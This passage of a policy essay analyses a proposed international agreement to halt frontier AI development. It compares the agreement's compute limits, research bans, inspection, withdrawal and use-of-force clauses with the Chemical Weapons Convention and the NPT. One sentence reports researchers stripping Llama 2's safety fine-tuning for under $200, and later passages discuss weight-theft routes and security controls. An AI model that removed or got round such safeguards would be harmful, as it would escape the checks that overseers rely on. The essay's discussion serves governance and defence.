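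In 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made from its V3 model largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. The research group Epoch AI estimated that this training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the limit would have ruled it out.

The same year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, trained a public Chinese model on 1,000 worked solutions. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, that is about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the limit. Under the agreement, anyone could own those chips without monitoring and do that much training without approval, unless the method broke the research rules.

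The limit therefore stops developers from repeating the most expensive improvements, but not from finding cheap ones. It also can't stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards, as Simon Lermen and colleagues did to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. The removal of safeguards matters less to Scher and colleagues, whose main concern is how capable the models become.

They can accept released models only if running them is reasonably safe. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. They also accept that once running a model can cause a catastrophe, controls have to cover its use as well as its training. Governments would need to judge again whether the models public when they signed were reasonably safe to run.

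In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with public weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it put the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at seven months, and most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. If governments froze development while the gap was this small, anyone with enough chips could keep running models about as good as the best of a few months earlier.

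The number of models is also growing, so Scher and colleagues' mid-2025 count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP is now best read as a minimum. If an agreement were signed later, more of these models would already exist, and no amendment could take back the public ones.

### Can a treaty restrict knowledge?

Algorithms are even harder to treat as objects, because people can carry them in their heads. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer is fifteen pages long. Article VIII of the MIRI agreement therefore restricts research, teaching and publishing, and doesn't mention possessing an algorithm.

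Scher and colleagues' first precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act made all data on making atomic weapons or producing fissionable material "restricted data" from the start, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Lawyers call such information "born secret", whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The rule covers people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist working privately could in principle create restricted data without meaning to. Congress relaxed the rule in 1954 to let companies build nuclear power stations.

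The rule's main test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and he wrote an article about it for the political magazine *The Progressive*. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in March. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the magazine published the article in November. A footnote in *Article VIII*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the Supreme Court therefore never had to decide whether "born secret" violates the right to free speech.

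The drafters treat this as an unresolved legal question, but the practical outcome is more worrying for an AI treaty. The court order stopped one magazine from publishing for six months and became useless when someone else published. Article VIII would have to restrain thousands of researchers in many countries.

Scher and colleagues also use cryptography as an example. American arms export rules treated encryption software as a munition, and Scher and colleagues write that the government used these rules until 1996 to prevent private companies from developing and using it more widely. The rules slowed commercial use but didn't keep the methods secret. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. In 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book, which people could export legally.

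In April 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code counts as speech. Later that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under milder export controls, most of which the government lifted in 2000. This does not seem an encouraging precedent for treaty limits on the transfer of model weights and algorithms.

Another American precedent is the "deemed export" rule, under which telling a foreign citizen about a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even within the United States. A treaty could make "transfer" apply to knowledge in the same way, but this would be a heavy burden for AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign citizens.

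A Dutch case that Scher and colleagues don't cite may be more useful to international negotiators. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish a paper in an American journal. The paper described how he had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether he had needed a licence. The case shows that export law outside the United States can apply to a scientific paper, and that applying it can be hard even for one paper whose dangers experts broadly understood.

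### The objections, and MIRI's narrower ban

In the United States, the main legal objection would be free speech. American courts are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance, and a treaty can't override the Constitution. The Wisconsin judge blocked Morland's article because he thought it might help a country build a hydrogen bomb. The government would have a much weaker case against a lecture on a slightly more efficient way to train models. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding. Restricting funding is legally safer, because a government can usually decline to pay for research without silencing anyone.

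Scientists could object that nobody can tell in advance which research is dangerous. The engineers who invented the transformer were working mainly on machine translation, which looks like the kind of specific application that Article VIII allows. The article would also restrict some safety work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about AI safety, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used this approach to make ChatGPT.

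Article VIII does not expressly exempt safety research. This gap is odd because Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the halt until researchers have a record of solving safety problems, and those researchers will probably need new training methods.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and they made the ban narrower than in the 2025 book draft:

| Research | 2025 book draft | MIRI agreement |
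|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricted if they improve a frontier model's abilities or efficiency | Restricted if they "significantly increase" abilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed |
| Training spread across many sites | Restricted | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored sites |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance towards superintelligence |
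| Better AI chips and ways to make them | Restricted | Restricted |
| Specific uses, such as drug discovery | No exemption | Allowed if general abilities don't improve |

In both drafts, officials sort restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that is illegal. A method that only made chatbots cheaper to run could be restricted under the book draft but probably wouldn't be under the MIRI agreement, which makes the agreement better for ordinary computer scientists.

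However, the narrower wording could miss many of the small improvements that can add up to the yearly efficiency gains the agreement is meant to slow. Each improvement could fall short of "significantly" or "dramatically", but together they would still make the training limits obsolete. The ban proposed in the draft's notes on the article is much broader, covering "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Negotiators would have to choose between the article's wording, which scientists might tolerate, and the broader ban, which the agreement needs.

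### Partial remedies

Treaties can do more about unreleased weights. Miotti's draft mentions information security as a duty members could impose on developers, but only for systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft bans larger systems outright, so the models most worth stealing would have no security rules while their owners arranged to dispose of them.

The CWC has a better arrangement. A member must secure its chemical weapons stores and stop all movement out of them, except for destruction, by the time it declares its weapons. It must also declare past transfers of more than a tonne a year since 1946. An AI treaty could require developers to declare where they keep each copy of their unreleased weights and who else has received one, and forbid new copies outside the declared sites. This would rely on developers being honest about past copies and transfers, but it would at least keep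 the number of copies from growing.

Such a rule would fit what security experts already recommend. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways of attacking a company to steal its weights, and advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. The MIRI agreement already includes some safeguards for training data. Officials see it under supervision, the system logs their access, and inspectors may not remove storage devices. But developers must give the technical body copies of a monitored model on request, which creates more files to guard.

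Slowing the connection out of a data centre would give inspectors more time to detect the theft of a model. At ten megabits a second, a file the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven and a half days to send, roughly the time the IAEA allows for turning plutonium metal into bomb parts. Customers could still use the model, because text needs very little bandwidth. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outbound traffic to guard against theft. Article VII of the MIRI agreement already lets the technical body restrict a data centre's connections to prevent illegal training, so negotiators could extend that power to theft. Guards would still need to search people for portable drives.

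Developers could also keep the weights encrypted, with the keys locked inside tamper-resistant chips. Destroying those chips would make every encrypted copy useless, and inspectors could watch. This comes closest to what the CWC means by destruction. But it works only if nobody ever made an unencrypted copy, so it would suit future models better than existing ones.

For knowledge, paying researchers may work better than trying to keep ideas secret. Scher and colleagues cite one of the few international precedents, the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up after the Cold War to give Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building nuclear weapons depends on practical skills that are never written down and could fade if people stopped using them. Training the largest AI models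 probably depends on similar skills. A long halt might erode them even if every important paper stayed online, but that would take many years, and the training that the agreement still allows would preserve some of them.

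## What happens to the borrowed rules on inspection, disputes and withdrawal?

A government that hides chips won't declare them, so a treaty needs a way to inspect undeclared sites. The CWC calls this a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues write that they modelled Article X of the MIRI agreement on it, but they reversed the rule that decides whether an inspection takes place.

### Who can stop a challenge inspection?

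Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place under another member's control. The request goes to both the Executive Council and the Director-General, and preparations start once the Director-General has checked the paperwork. The accused state may get only twelve hours' notice before inspectors arrive. The council can stop the inspection only if it decides, within twelve hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. That decision needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

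The MIRI agreement requires consensus in a council that starts with only the United States and China. Part X of the CWC's Verification Annex sets the convention's deadline for access.

| | CWC | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | Any member | Any party, or the council itself |
| Council's role | Can stop an inspection within 12 hours | Must approve an inspection, with no deadline |
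| Accused state's vote | None | The United States and China keep theirs |
| Inspection team | Director-General picks it | Accuser and accused both approve it |
| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

A CWC inspection goes ahead unless the council blocks it, while a MIRI inspection needs the council's approval. If the United States asked to inspect a Chinese army base because its intelligence agencies suspected an undeclared data centre there, China could stop the inspection under the CWC's rule only if 31 other governments called the request frivolous, abusive or out of scope. Under the MIRI rule, China's own vote would be enough to block it. The United States could block a Chinese request to inspect a site in Nevada the same way, and either government could shield an ally.

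In their note on precedent, Scher and colleagues quote only the first half of the CWC's sentence on requesting an inspection. The second half gives the requesting state the right "to have this inspection conducted anywhere without delay", whereas the MIRI agreement gives most of its members only the right to request one.

One argument for the veto is that neither government is likely to sign without some protection for its military secrets. The United States has already claimed a veto under the CWC. Congress's 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention allows no such refusal. Scher and colleagues also expect the two governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. But they concede that spying may not work inside military facilities, where a challenge inspection would be most useful.

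One advantage of the MIRI rule over the CWC's is that the MIRI council can propose an inspection based on its own analysts' findings, so no government has to make the accusation. The CWC's secretariat can't start an investigation until a member asks for one (OPCW, 2025).

Negotiators couldn't copy the CWC's voting rule unchanged, because a council of two would have nobody left to vote on an American request to inspect a Chinese site. Every such request would then go ahead, which might be a good result, and the limit of twenty a year would prevent harassment. The INF Treaty also had no vote and a quota that started at twenty inspections a year, though its inspectors visited only sites that the two sides had listed.

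### A procedure that nobody has used

The CWC's rule is strong as written, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members have preferred less confrontational procedures. After the Salisbury poisoning, for example, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples there instead of demanding access to Russian laboratories.

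In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls for the OPCW to identify those responsible and asks Sudan to investigate the allegations against it and share the findings.

Governments probably avoid requesting inspections because one that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might clear a guilty state. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. Scher and colleagues are citing a mechanism that states have accepted but never used.

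Inspectors also depend on routine preparations. The OPCW reports that by May 2025, 51 members hadn't named the points of entry where inspectors may arrive, and 107 hadn't provided information about radio frequencies for inspectors to use. Members of the MIRI agreement would have to arrange all this in advance to meet its 24-hour deadline.

A lack of money can also stop inspections. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid its full share. Its Director-General planned to pause operational activities in December. Under Article III of the MIRI agreement, only council members contribute to the regular budget, so the United States and China would at first pay for everything. Either could severely disrupt the inspectors' work by paying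 late.

### Five days to explain

CWC members are supposed to try talking before they demand an inspection, and a state asked for clarification has ten days to reply. Article XI of the MIRI agreement gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge such a request and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter deadline because digital developments spread quickly, and they think it may need to be shorter still.

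On their assumptions about chip speed, about 2,300 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in five days, so a site of that size could reach the limit before its government had to reply. Article XI would work better if it required the accused state to pause the suspected activity while it prepared its reply.

The shorter deadline is sensible, but the MIRI agreement leaves out the CWC's requirement that the accused state provide enough information to answer the concern and explain how that information resolves it. It requires the state only to "provide clarification", so a one-line denial might be enough.

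A CWC member that isn't satisfied can also ask for a report by a group of experts, or for a special session of the council, which it may attend. If the council hasn't resolved the matter after 60 days, the member can request a special session of the whole membership, whereas the MIRI procedure ends with the council.

### Who decides on penalties?

Article XII of the CWC leaves penalties to the conference of all members, usually on the council's recommendation. The conference can suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures that comply with international law, and refer grave cases to the United Nations. In April 2021 it voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW.

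The MIRI council could impose much tougher penalties. It could require extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend an attack. But it would first have to determine that a violation had occurred. It decides by consensus, so it could not find against the United States or China without the accused government's agreement.

The OPCW's members have argued about a similar conflict of interest. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) opposed Russia's attempt to return to the Executive Council, on the grounds that a state in breach of the convention shouldn't help decide how to implement it. Russia had lost its seat in a 2023 election, whereas the MIRI agreement has no elections to its council.

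Scher and colleagues also borrow from Article XIV of the CWC, under which the council can help settle a dispute in whatever way it thinks appropriate. They leave out the article's option of referring disputes to the International Court of Justice. Miotti's dispute clause is not backed by a council or penalties.

### Errors in the notes on precedent

Besides crediting the NPT with the IAEA's Board of Governors, the notes in the MIRI agreement make several mistakes about the CWC:

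| Claim in the notes | What the treaties contain |
|---|---|
| Challenge inspections come from "Part X" of the CWC, or in another note "Part IX" | Article IX creates the right, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets the procedure |
| Article VII of the CWC restricts the production and transfer of listed precursors | Article VI does this, for Schedule 1 chemicals |
| Article XII of the CWC lets the Executive Council recommend remedies | Article XII gives this power to the conference of all members |
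| MIRI's Article XI(2) follows Article XIV of the CWC | One sentence in it comes almost word for word from Article IX(3) |

According to the OPCW's lists of the annex's parts and the convention's articles, Part IX covers ordinary chemical plants and Article VII covers national implementation. A legal editor could correct most of these slips in an afternoon. The mistake about Article XII is more serious, because a reader relying on the note wouldn't realise that the MIRI agreement moves decisions on penalties from some 190 governments to two.

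The notes also don't credit the CWC for some of the wording in Article III of the MIRI agreement. That article describes the coalition's job in nearly the same words as Article VIII of the CWC, and both contain the phrase "including those for international verification of compliance with it". Both texts make the Director-General the "head and chief administrative officer", with a four-year term that can be renewed once. The note on Article III mentions the CWC only for challenge inspections.

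The MIRI agreement's wording on the Director-General is also similar to the CWC's, but the CWC's conference appoints its Director-General, while the MIRI council both appoints its own and can recall them. In 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss their Director-General, José Bustani, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A Director-General under the MIRI agreement would have less protection. Both governments would have to agree on a recall, but either could block a second term, so the Director-General would have a reason to avoid offending either government.

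### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

All these treaties use nearly the same formula for withdrawal, which goes back to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A state may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state that wants to leave is therefore the judge of its own reasons. The conditions attached to the formula vary more:

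| Treaty | Notice | Must it give reasons? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article X | 3 months | Yes | Must notify the Security Council |
| CWC, Article XVI | 90 days | Yes | Must notify the Security Council |
| 2017 nuclear ban, Article 17 | 12 months | Yes | Stays bound while at war |
| Miotti draft, Article XIII | 6 months | Yes | None |
| MIRI agreement, Article XV | 12 months | No | Must give up large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

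(The most recent study of exit from AI treaties, by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets three.)

Miotti cut the 2017 treaty's notice period from twelve months to six and dropped its rule about war. Scher and colleagues kept the twelve months but dropped the duty to give reasons. Dropping that duty looks like a mistake, because written reasons give other governments something to negotiate about during the notice period. Scher and colleagues should also restore the duty to notify the Security Council, which could then discuss the withdrawal before it took effect.

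### North Korea and the NPT

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

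North Korea gave its reasons for withdrawing from the NPT in 2003, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution, as Finke recounts. Many NPT members don't recognise the withdrawal, but this didn't stop the weapons programme. The members have never formally settled North Korea's status, and at a meeting in 2003 the chair avoided the issue by keeping the country's nameplate himself.

The reactor and fuel rods North Korea still had when its notice period ended mattered more than the length of that period. As a member of the NPT, it had acquired a working reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium, and Article X of the treaty didn't require it to hand them over.

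Article XV of the MIRI agreement addresses that weakness. During the twelve months, a departing state must move its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say they found no ready precedent for this. The requirement is the right response to the North Korean case, but a government that wanted to build superintelligence would probably keep its chips, as North Korea kept its fuel rods. It would also keep its researchers and any hidden copies of its models.

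The clause may also discourage governments from joining. The agreement counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology as advanced, a category that includes processors for phones and many cars. If South Korea joined and later left, it would have to give up or disable much of its largest export industry, whereas a country that never joined would have no such duty. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way to leave before they sign, since their views on AI may change quickly.

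### What is a notice period worth?

A country with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP of training in less than three hours. In two months it could do 500 times as much. A notice period therefore protects other countries only if the limits and inspectors stay in place until the last day and the chips are gone by then. The MIRI agreement, as written, meets both conditions. Under Miotti's draft, inspections might never have started, so six months' notice would do little more than warn other countries.

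Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because he worries that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to match the leading members and start building data centres to house them. Members would then need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, but one company has finished a frontier facility in about four. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites require longer notice than Finke recommends.

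Finke assumes a limit close to the size of today's largest training runs. Under the MIRI agreement's much lower limit, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could exceed the cap in twelve days, long before any member's withdrawal notice expired. Members would then do better to raise the limit or stop the outsider than to withdraw. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

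He also points out that a government might want to leave because the treaty had achieved its purpose. None of the older agreements he surveyed defines when that point has been reached. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a long record of solving safety problems, but don't include them in their draft articles. A member that thought AI had become safe would have to persuade both the United States and China, or claim an emergency.

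Finke instead proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would suggest conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would make it easier for cautious governments to sign, but a government that wanted to resume training could refuse to agree on conditions and wait for the agreement to end.

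Scher and colleagues mention technical ways to make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or members could make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These methods wouldn't depend on the departing state's cooperation. But each government would have to give a rival the power to switch off its data centres, and a fault or a hacker might also shut them down.

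### The use of force

Article XII of the MIRI agreement lets a party take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. The targets can include states that never joined or have left. The actions range from computer sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the party must first try sanctions or diplomacy. It must also publish its aims and its conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

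Under these rules, a government would need more permission to inspect a suspected data centre than to bomb it, because actions such as bombing need no prior vote. The Executive Council reviews each of these actions afterwards, when the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

None of the three older treaties authorises a member to attack anyone. The NPT has no clause on penalties, and the IAEA reports violations to the Security Council. The CWC allows at most collective measures that comply with international law. Under the Montreal Protocol, members usually respond to a violation with technical and financial help, though they can also suspend a country's rights.

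Scher and colleagues think other treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. They prefer to state it because deterrence works better when governments know what to expect, and because a written clause can limit what an attacker may do. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

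The legal objection is that the UN Charter already forbids most of this. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force between states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a project to develop superintelligence might be years from harming anyone. Under Article 103, the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

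A member arguably consented to such attacks when it joined, but it would surely withdraw that consent once an attack was launched. A non-party hasn't consented, and a treaty can't take away its rights. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act first. If they are right about the danger, waiting for an armed attack would be pointless, but that is an argument for changing the law or asking the Security Council to authorise force. The council couldn't authorise force against the United States, China or any other permanent member that used its veto.

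The precedents Scher and colleagues cite show that states do attack weapons programmes, but they don't show that the attacks are lawful. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a violation of the Charter. They also cite the council's 2006 resolution on North Korea to show that a state remains subject to protective action after it leaves a treaty. But that resolution imposed sanctions and didn't authorise force.

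Attacks can also end inspections. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and didn't return for almost four years. After the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. An AI agreement that depends on inspectors in data centres could lose them in the same way.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition that bombed Syria in April 2018 should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Negotiators could amend Article XII to forbid an attack until the accused state had refused or obstructed an inspection. The United States and China would first have to give up their veto over inspections.
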